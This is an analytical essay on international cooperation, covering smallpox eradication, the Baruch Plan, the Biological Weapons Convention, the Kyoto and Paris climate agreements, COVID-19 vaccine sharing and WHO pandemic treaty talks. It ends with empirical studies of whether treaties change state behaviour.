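In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced a smallpox outbreak without enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report where the cases were, then vaccinated people around those cases and in the places the virus was likely to reach next. The outbreak ended although most of the population had received no vaccine. The eradication programme made this its main method, called surveillance and ring vaccination. It suited smallpox because the rash is easy to recognise,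 patients rarely infect others before they look ill, and a vaccine given within a few days of exposure usually still works.

Eradicating smallpox depended on keeping the average number of new infections per patient below one. Suppose an area has 100 cases and each patient infects 0.8 others on average. After 20 rounds of infection, which take most of a year, about one case is left. If the average is 1.2, there are more than 3,800. A modest improvement in finding cases can therefore determine whether an outbreak dies out or grows.

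The method seemed to be failing in India in 1974, when a severe epidemic and better searching brought recorded cases to nearly 190,000. The health minister of Bihar state wanted to return to mass vaccination. Foege later recalled that a local doctor objected at a meeting, saying that when a house burns in his village, people pour their water on that house, not on all the others. The minister gave the teams another month, and cases began to fall. India had its last case in May 1975.

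The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. Teams vaccinated more than 50,000 people in the area. In 1978 the virus killed a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who worked above a smallpox laboratory. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

### A weakest-link task

Eradication depends on the country that does least. East Pakistan had rid itself of smallpox by 1970, but the war of 1971 drove millions into India, and returning refugees carried the virus back to what was now Bangladesh. As long as any country had smallpox, the rest had to keep vaccinating. The United States had recorded no cases since 1949 but kept vaccinating children until the early 1970s, and the vaccine killed several Americans a year.

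The last countries to eliminate smallpox had the least reason to hurry. In Ethiopia the common form of the disease killed only about one patient in a hundred, and the health ministry cared more about malaria. Rich countries had much more to gain from Ethiopia's success, so it made sense for them to pay for it. The whole intensified programme cost about $300 million, a third of it from international donors. The WHO estimated that eradication saved the world more than $1 billion a year in vaccination, treatment, quarantine and lost work, enough to repay the cost in under four months.

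These figures help explain why the Cold War did not prevent cooperation. The Soviet Union, which feared infection from its Asian neighbours, donated hundreds of millions of doses of a dried vaccine that kept well in the heat. The United States supplied staff and ran a large campaign in West and Central Africa. Neither side could use the other's contribution against it, and both wanted to stop vaccinating their own people.

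The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on eradicating smallpox, but their trust did not extend to control of the virus. While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate the disease, the Soviet military was secretly developing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because people born afterwards have no immunity. Two official stocks remain, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, and governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them.

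A ban has an even less definite end than an eradication campaign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed major arms and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. The parties to the ozone treaty may have to watch for illegal factories as long as anyone can profit from running one.

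### How much wisdom did they need?

Many of the people involved judged badly. DuPont fought a correct theory for more than a decade, and British and French officials defended their own producers. Donald Hodel, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty. Even the governments that wanted to act chose a target in 1987 that would not have solved the problem. The head of the organisation running the smallpox campaign expected it to fail, and its original strategy was wrong for the most crowded countries. Some vaccinators also acted indefensibly. In South Asia, teams broke into houses at night and vaccinated people by force.

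The efforts succeeded anyway because people noticed errors while there was still time to correct them. Scientists measured chlorine and ozone every year, and the treaty's members met regularly to revise its schedules. Smallpox teams counted cases every week, so they could compare methods and drop the ones that failed. A few people, including Molina, Rowland, Zhdanov and Foege, showed unusual foresight. But they needed organisations that could act on what they had noticed, and most of the officials who carried out the work only had to respond to evidence and money.

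### Were both cases easy?

Skeptics object that these were easy problems. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be cheap. Smallpox has no animal host from which it could spread back to people, and one dose of vaccine protects for years. On this view, neither success is evidence that states can handle a problem like climate change, where the whole economy depends on the dangerous activity.

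Neither problem looked easy beforehand, although people who know the outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. In the mid-1980s manufacturers said that many uses of CFCs had no acceptable substitute, and they had little reason to look for one while CFCs were legal. After the ban became certain, electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC discovered that they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning altogether. The treaty was thus partly responsible for the cheap substitutes. Earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed, so Candau's pessimism about smallpox was reasonable at the time.

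The reply defends the participants' reputations better than it defends the wider lesson. The campaign to eradicate yellow fever failed because monkeys carry the disease, and no amount of foresight would have changed that. Smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated, despite a well-funded campaign against polio that has lasted decades. The nature of the problem evidently mattered a great deal, even if nobody could be sure of it in advance. The best conclusion is that some problems that look intractable can be solved, and that governments may learn which ones only by trying. A wider sample of treaties is needed to establish how often governments will be right, because two famous successes can't show that any more than Tuchman's disasters could show how often governments are foolish.

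It was equally important that, unlike with other global problems, few states could gain power over a rival by cheating. Countries that kept using CFCs gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators, and they gained nothing by letting smallpox persist in their villages. The exception was the virus's potential use as a weapon, and cooperation failed in that area.

### What changes when failure is final

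Neither ozone loss nor smallpox threatened extinction. Humanity had lived with smallpox for centuries, and even the simulated world with a third of its ozone left would still have been inhabited. Like climate negotiations, the two cases are therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if they believed survival was at stake. Both successes also depended on seeing the damage first, which may not be possible with an existential risk. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol after the ozone hole had appeared, and the harm from smallpox was obvious long before the eradication campaign.

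A second attempt can greatly improve the chance of success in a weakest-link task. Suppose each of the 31 countries that had smallpox in 1967 had an independent 95 per cent chance of eliminating it in a single attempt. The chance that all 31 would succeed is 0.95^31, or about 20 per cent. If every country that failed could try once more, the chance would rise to about 93 per cent. The smallpox teams had many attempts, and Bangladesh needed a second one. If 31 countries each had to keep an engineered virus from escaping, and one escape could kill everyone, there would be no second attempt, so the same 95 per cent odds for each country would give about a 20 per cent chance that all would succeed.

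## Agreements that failed or fell short

The smallpox teams could recover from mistakes because they had years to correct them. In 1946 governments tried to bring the atom bomb under common control, but they had much less time, since one country had the bomb and another was working on it, and they failed. Later attempts to ban biological weapons, slow climate change and share vaccines achieved more, but all have fallen short of their supporters' hopes. Errors of judgement, conflicting interests and mistrust each contributed, in very different proportions.

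### The Baruch Plan

The first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946, created a commission to find a way to eliminate atomic weapons. Two months later American advisers under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant itself. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied much of the reasoning. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive for a bomb, so inspectors visiting a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. If only the authority could run such plants, finding a government running one would prove a violation.

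The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the commission on 14 June. Punishment for violators would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

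Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its whole stock, about nine bombs, and then trust a closed dictatorship to police itself. Going first is worthwhile on average only if the likely benefit of a working agreement outweighs the risk that the rival cheats. If a government would lose nine times as much from being cheated as it would gain from a working agreement, it must put the chance of cheating below 10 per cent, and neither government trusted the other nearly that much. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

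Inspection was itself a threat to Joseph Stalin, because foreigners travelling freely could report where Soviet factories were and how badly the war had damaged the country. In June 1947 the Soviets offered periodic inspection of declared sites, but the Americans wanted a system that could also find undeclared ones. The two sides also argued at length over Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishing violations. This probably mattered less, because no voting rule could make other states fight a great power that broke the treaty. Acheson had opposed the change, and it let the Soviets complain that a body with a pro-American majority would judge them.

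The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it went no further. The first Soviet reactor had started up in Moscow five days before the vote, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether the plan was sincere and whether any version could have succeeded. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither power would take the risks the other demanded. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) puts more weight on Stalin, who was determined to have a bomb and had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build one. Hatz summarises two recent accounts. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a rare period when influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly, until Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty,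 secrecy and domestic politics weakened their support. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the other side can be foolish to accept even a sincere offer. Oppenheimer's group meant what it proposed, but Holloway's evidence makes it doubtful that better terms would have persuaded Stalin. American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build their own bomb, and they took four. A government that expected a short monopoly might have offered more for an agreement, but it would still have had to trust Stalin.

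### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was easier to agree on because its main sponsors had less to give up. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, after advisers told him the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and nearly 190 have joined. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

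The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak in the late 1980s. One plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months of wartime production.

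The first sign of this programme visible to outsiders was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson's team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat laboratory, had already described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits petered out within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw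 Russia's military laboratories.

Mistrust helped cause this violation as well as hide it. Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. His account of his own motives deserves some caution, and Soviet generals may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. Still, inspections in the 1970s could have tested the belief before tens of thousands of jobs depended on it.

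Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of declarations, visits and investigations in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection had some force, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 sites could make weapons and ten do. Inspectors who recognise 80 per cent of the weapons sites and wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the innocent ones would accuse eight guilty sites and about 200 innocent ones, so only about one accusation in 26 would be right.

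Yet the same inspectors would very likely have noticed something wrong in a programme as large as the Soviet one. If they had a 20% chance of missing each of ten weapons sites, and their errors were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million. Imperfect inspection is therefore more useful against a large military programme than against a single laboratory, but the draft's critics tended to judge it by how well it would detect the laboratory.

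Talks on verification have gone slowly since. In 2022 the members set up a working group that was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on two less disputed proposals, a scientific advisory body and a technical assistance scheme. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Inspectors would still need access to laboratories, whatever software they used. The convention still has no inspectors and has a support office of about four people, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs around 500.

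### From Kyoto to Paris

Verification is much easier for carbon dioxide, since governments can estimate a country's emissions fairly well from the coal, oil and gas it burns. Climate agreements have still mostly failed, because each country is tempted to free ride on the others' cuts.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrial countries, which as a group promised to reduce greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, from 2008 to 2012. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 and Japan 6. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted them, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada ratified it but let emissions rise far above its target, and in 2011 announced its withdrawal. The government said buying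 enough credits from other countries to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully participated in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits. But much of the reduction came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which began before the protocol negotiations. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The targets bound a group of countries whose share of emissions was shrinking, and a country could avoid the penalty for missing its target, a larger cut in the next period, by leaving.

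In the 2015 Paris Agreement, negotiators gave up binding targets in exchange for nearly universal membership. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each chooses its own pledge, reports on its progress and submits a stronger pledge every five years, but faces no penalty for missing a pledge. Negotiators hoped countries would do more once they saw others acting.

How much the Paris Agreement has improved the outlook depends partly on which earlier projection is used for comparison. Greenpeace International puts the warming projected at the time of the agreement at 3 to 3.5°C, while Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* says scientists then thought the world could warm by as much as 5°C. The 3 to 3.5°C range is the fairer comparison because 5°C is an upper limit. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) updates its projections every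 year in its Emissions Gap Report.

| Edition of the UNEP report | Warming by 2100 on current policies | Warming if countries fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The first two rows come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the last from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The latter adds that warming would be about 2.1°C if countries also met their longer-term net-zero targets. Compared with Greenpeace's figures, current policies have removed between 0.2 and 0.7°C of projected warming. The Paris Agreement is not responsible for all of that reduction. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) notes that renewable energy has boomed since the agreement, and cheaper solar panels would have displaced some coal without it. But the agreement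 may have encouraged the policies that helped make the panels cheap.

The pledges themselves are far too weak to meet the 1.5°C goal. The lowest-warming path back to 1.5°C that UNEP considered requires emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Existing pledges, if kept, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. Even on that path, warming would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century.

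In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. According to Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, UNEP had expected the withdrawal to cancel about 0.1°C of the projected improvement. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) quotes UNEP author Anne Olhoff, who attributes the worse outlook in 2026 to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. The withdrawal also made the remaining members look more reliable than they are, because UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculations. That change accounts for most of the apparent narrowing of the gap between what countries promise and what they do.

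A withdrawal could do more harm if other countries copied it, but the 2025 figures show no general collapse. Among the six largest emitters, emissions rose in the United States, China and Indonesia and fell in India, Russia and the European Union, according to preliminary data cited by NDTV. The American increase was the largest of any country.

The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey (COP31) ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* describes this as the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others wanted faster action and preferred no text to one that left this out. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal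 collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) explains that decisions need consensus, so a single country can block one. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, two thirds of the members could have adopted a tighter schedule over the objections of the rest.

Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that, despite the collapse, countries adopted decisions on separate matters, and an earlier promise to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035 still stands. But countries could not agree on the baseline, so the target amount is undefined. Ana Toni, chief executive of the previous conference, pointed out that countries do not need consensus to carry out what they have already agreed.

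The governments in Antalya already knew enough climate science to understand their own positions. Saudi Arabia depends on oil exports, while the Marshall Islands may disappear under the sea. The Saudi negotiator also argued that Arab countries had produced less than 2 per cent of historical emissions and that rich industrial countries should bear most of the burden. That is a reasonable claim about fairness, and it also serves Saudi Arabia's interests as an oil exporter.

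### A vaccine in eleven months

COVID-19 threatened every country at once, which gave governments a strong reason to cooperate quickly. Scientists did so almost immediately. On 11 January 2020 the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, publish the virus's genome online. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome appeared. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

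Governments were less open. Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before Zhang released it, but officials had restricted publication, and they closed his laboratory for "rectification" the day after he released it. On 14 January the WHO repeated a Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of the virus spreading between people. Many other governments then wasted much of February, although the evidence was public by then. These errors did damage, some of it because officials had withheld the facts.

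Countries had conflicting interests in the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that governments had reserved nearly 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Rich countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved 51 per cent of these doses, or about six times as many per person as everyone else. COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for all countries, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022. India, whose largest manufacturer was one of COVAX's main suppliers, held back exports in spring 2021 while its own hospitals were overwhelmed. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries.

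Some of the buying was sensible insurance. Nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work, so a government that ordered five might expect to use two. A president who sent doses abroad while voters were dying at home would also probably have lost office. Even so, many people died because governments put their own citizens first. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use, and that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021.

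### An agreement nobody can sign yet

In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement to prevent a repetition. It will come into force after 60 countries ratify it, but none has been able to so far because the members postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries need the annex before they can sign or ratify the agreement, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), a copy of a WHO statement.

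Countries that find a dangerous virus send samples and genetic sequences quickly to laboratories elsewhere. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The dispute is over how binding the manufacturers' commitment should be.

According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogen sequences. Poorer countries object that companies that can't be identified will owe nothing in return. The African countries have proposed instead that samples and data stay under national or regional control, and that manufacturers sign a contract with the WHO before seeing them. Pakistan's delegate responded to the view that companies can get the sequences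 elsewhere by saying that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back", as reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

Countries have reason to doubt that they will benefit from sharing virus samples or reporting outbreaks. Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007 because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from the region. If early vaccines would be worth three times what a country loses in trade by reporting an outbreak, reporting is worthwhile only if the country thinks it has a better than one-in-three chance of getting them.

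The Indonesian dispute also gives reason for hope, because it led in 2011 to an agreement under which companies that use shared flu samples promise vaccines or other help in return. That agreement covers only influenza. Negotiators working on the wider annex missed their first deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Their ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, though the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported significant progress on both halves of the exchange, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeats the aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly.

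Ratification will then take still more time, and an outbreak could easily come before it is complete. The United States, which has many of the most important vaccine companies, also left the WHO in January 2026.

### Who has to go first

Three of these negotiations stalled over who had to act first. Baruch wanted Soviet inspections before American disarmament. Poor countries must share a virus before anyone can make the vaccine they are promised, and many of them will not cut emissions much faster until they receive the money that rich countries have pledged. In each case, the side that goes first gives something up for a promise it cannot enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided this problem by having everyone renounce the weapons together, but only by omitting any way to verify that they had.

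Parties can sometimes divide an exchange into small steps so that neither risks much at once. This suits money and vaccines, because a fund can release payments as emissions fall, and companies can sign contracts before an outbreak begins. It would have worked badly for nuclear weapons in 1946. The United States could have dismantled its nine bombs one at a time as inspections spread, but the last bomb would have mattered far more than the first, and American scientists would still have known how to make another.

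The agreements also needed domestic political support. An American president needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and 95 senators had voted against exempting developing countries, so Kyoto had no chance of ratification. Because the Paris targets are not binding, one president could join without the Senate's approval and another could leave the same way. A more demanding treaty would have been harder for the United States to leave, but the country might well never have joined.

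Mistrust was the main obstacle in the two weapons cases, and conflicting interests were the main obstacle over climate and vaccines. Mistakes made all four worse, but they mattered least in the climate talks, where governments mostly understood what they were doing. These problems need different remedies. Payments might persuade an oil exporter or a vaccine company, but they would not have reassured Stalin. Even perfect inspections of Saudi emissions would not give Saudi Arabia a reason to cut them.

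The cases also differ in how much a partial success is worth. After Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the cuts that other countries had made still reduced warming a little, and COVID-19 vaccines saved 20 million people in their first year even though they were distributed unfairly. But a ban on biological weapons can fail even if almost every country complies, because a single violator may be enough to cause a disaster.

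## What treaties achieve on average

The Montreal Protocol and the Baruch Plan are famous because the first worked very well and the second failed completely. States have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, most of them far more obscure, so the famous cases are a tiny and unusual sample. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, argues that case studies and game theory cannot convincingly show which arrangements worked better than others. A case study can trace how one treaty changed one country's policy, but to learn whether trade limits or inspections make treaties work, researchers have to compare how often successful and failed treaties had them.

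### What would have happened anyway

A treaty's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened under it and what would have happened without it. This effect can differ greatly from compliance, as two hypothetical pollution treaties show.

| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution when states sign | 100 | 100 |
| Limit in the treaty | 90 | 60 |
| Pollution ten years later | 88 | 72 |
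| Pollution ten years later without the treaty | 92 | 100 |
| Do the members comply? | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual effect | 4 | 28 |

Treaty B prevented seven times as much pollution as treaty A, even though B's members broke their promise and A's members kept theirs. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal discuss a score that divides the pollution a treaty prevents by the largest possible improvement. If the best pollution level for the group as a whole is 60 in both cases, A scores 4/32, or about 0.13, and B scores 28/40, or 0.7.

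A treaty has no effect on pollution if pollution would have fallen just as far without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so researchers often compare members with non-members. But governments choose whether to join, and those that find a treaty easy to keep are the most likely to do so. Suppose 60 of 100 countries would let their citizens pay freely for foreign goods whether or not they signed a treaty requiring it. Of these 60 countries, 50 sign, as do 10 of the other 40. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, 83 per cent of members still allow free payments, compared with 25 per cent of non-members, so the comparison wrongly suggests that the treaty has a large effect.

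Political scientists have argued over a real promise of this kind, which governments make to the International Monetary Fund. Beth Simmons had found that governments that made the promise mostly kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that it mainly screened governments, separating those already willing to comply from the rest. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and they disputed von Stein's statistical assumptions. Their first point is surely right. If the invented treaty changed five of its ten reluctant members, compliance would rise from 83 to 92 per cent, and most of the gap between members and non-members would still be due to screening.

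### Fifty-three treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to average such studies. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, led the work for ten years. His team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* These covered 53 treaties.

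The studies measured very different things, such as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic to compare them. A Z-statistic is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A value above about 2 or below about −2 counts as statistically significant.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had positive effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was associated even with two of the largest social benefits, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour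 and worse human rights practices.

The study also compared four ways of holding states to their commitments: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better.

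### How much the review can prove

Some treaties in a field can work even when the field shows no significant average effect. If one treaty in ten cuts the harm it addresses by 40 per cent and the rest do nothing, the average cut is 4 per cent, which a small set of studies could easily miss. Poirier and Hoffman's wording is more careful than the original paper's title. They acknowledge that many treaties outside trade have either not worked or had too little rigorous study to show that they did.

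Z-statistics also depend on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. A trade treaty that raises exports by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25, has a Z of 4. An arms treaty that cuts the number of wars by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 20, has a Z of 1.5 and looks like a failure. Economists can compare thousands of pairs of trading countries year after year, while wars are few, so trade treaties may score higher partly because there is more data on them.

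The result for children's rights is especially doubtful. Almost every state has joined that convention, most within a few years, which leaves hardly any non-members for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. That could explain why the convention failed to help, but it less easily explains why signing would make a government treat children worse. Some countries' records may already have been deteriorating, or they may have begun to count child labour more thoroughly, and either could produce the same figures.

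Still, the review is stronger evidence than a collection of anecdotes. Its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, planned the comparisons by policy field and enforcement mechanism in advance, so the researchers did not choose them for their striking results. Screening should also usually make treaties look more effective than they are, because willing states join first. If treaties in a field show no benefit despite this advantage, their defenders need to explain why.

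Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found the largest benefits, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from its entry into force found none. Poirier told Nautilus that the negotiations might matter more than the resulting law, since they bring governments into contact with international bodies, often involve civil society groups and attract news coverage. Another possible explanation is that some governments may sign in the year they have already decided to change their policy, in which case the treaty did not cause the change.

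### Keeping easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) built a general argument on this suspicion in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, who had found that states mostly keep their agreements although hardly anyone punishes violators. These scholars blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and recommended clearer procedures, technical help and openness instead of sanctions.

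Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and in a district that has not. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments can choose treaties they know they will keep.

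On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer larger gains but also make cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

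Arms control gives the argument some support. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded far more, since it limited the great powers' warships, and it had more trouble with cheating than any other arms agreement. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than they had announced. Downs and colleagues concede that later agreements to cut missiles and warheads look demanding, but the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say what it would have built without them.

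The paper is less convincing on the Montreal Protocol. It cites research that found the treaty mostly formalized cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. That may be true of the rich countries in the first few years, but it does not explain why China and India joined after the parties offered them money, or why the members went on to ban the chemicals altogether.

Trade fits the theory better. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the judgement against it, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments and founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, they also removed this veto, so that retaliation could go ahead unless every member objected. This suggests that governments thought deeper commitments needed stronger enforcement. Countries can also retaliate against a trading partner when a treaty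 provides no penalty, which complicates the review's finding that enforcement clauses made no difference to trade treaties.

### Partial success in environmental agreements

Two teams tried to estimate the effects of agreements by asking specialists to judge what would have happened without each one. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues studied 14 agreements for *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), including two non-environmental ones, on nuclear non-proliferation and satellite communications. Young and others built a database of 23 environmental agreements. Both teams split the agreements into parts and periods to get more cases. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) later compared the two teams' results.

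On a scale from 0 to 1, agreements in the study by Miles and his team averaged 0.66 for changing behaviour but only 0.46 for solving the problem. The database contained 80 cases where states had met or exceeded their obligations, and the specialists thought the agreement was a large cause in 52 of them. For the other 28, a critic could say that the promise was easy to keep or that states complied mainly for other reasons.

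The database also allowed a rough test of the argument about depth. If states comply only with shallow agreements, compliance should be worse for agreements with more demanding and detailed rules, but it was better, with a correlation of about 0.4. However, the specialists rated how demanding the rules were, which only approximates how far the rules departed from what states would have done anyway. Agreements that relied on enforcement did about as well as those that relied on help and persuasion, which counts somewhat against both camps and against Hoffman's advice.

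The difficulty of the problem mattered a great deal. Miles and his team estimated a 95 per cent chance of a major improvement in behaviour when a capable organisation faced a well-understood problem on which interests did not clash badly, but only an 11 per cent chance when a weak organisation faced a poorly understood problem with a severe clash of interests. Their model used only 37 cases, so the exact figures are unreliable.

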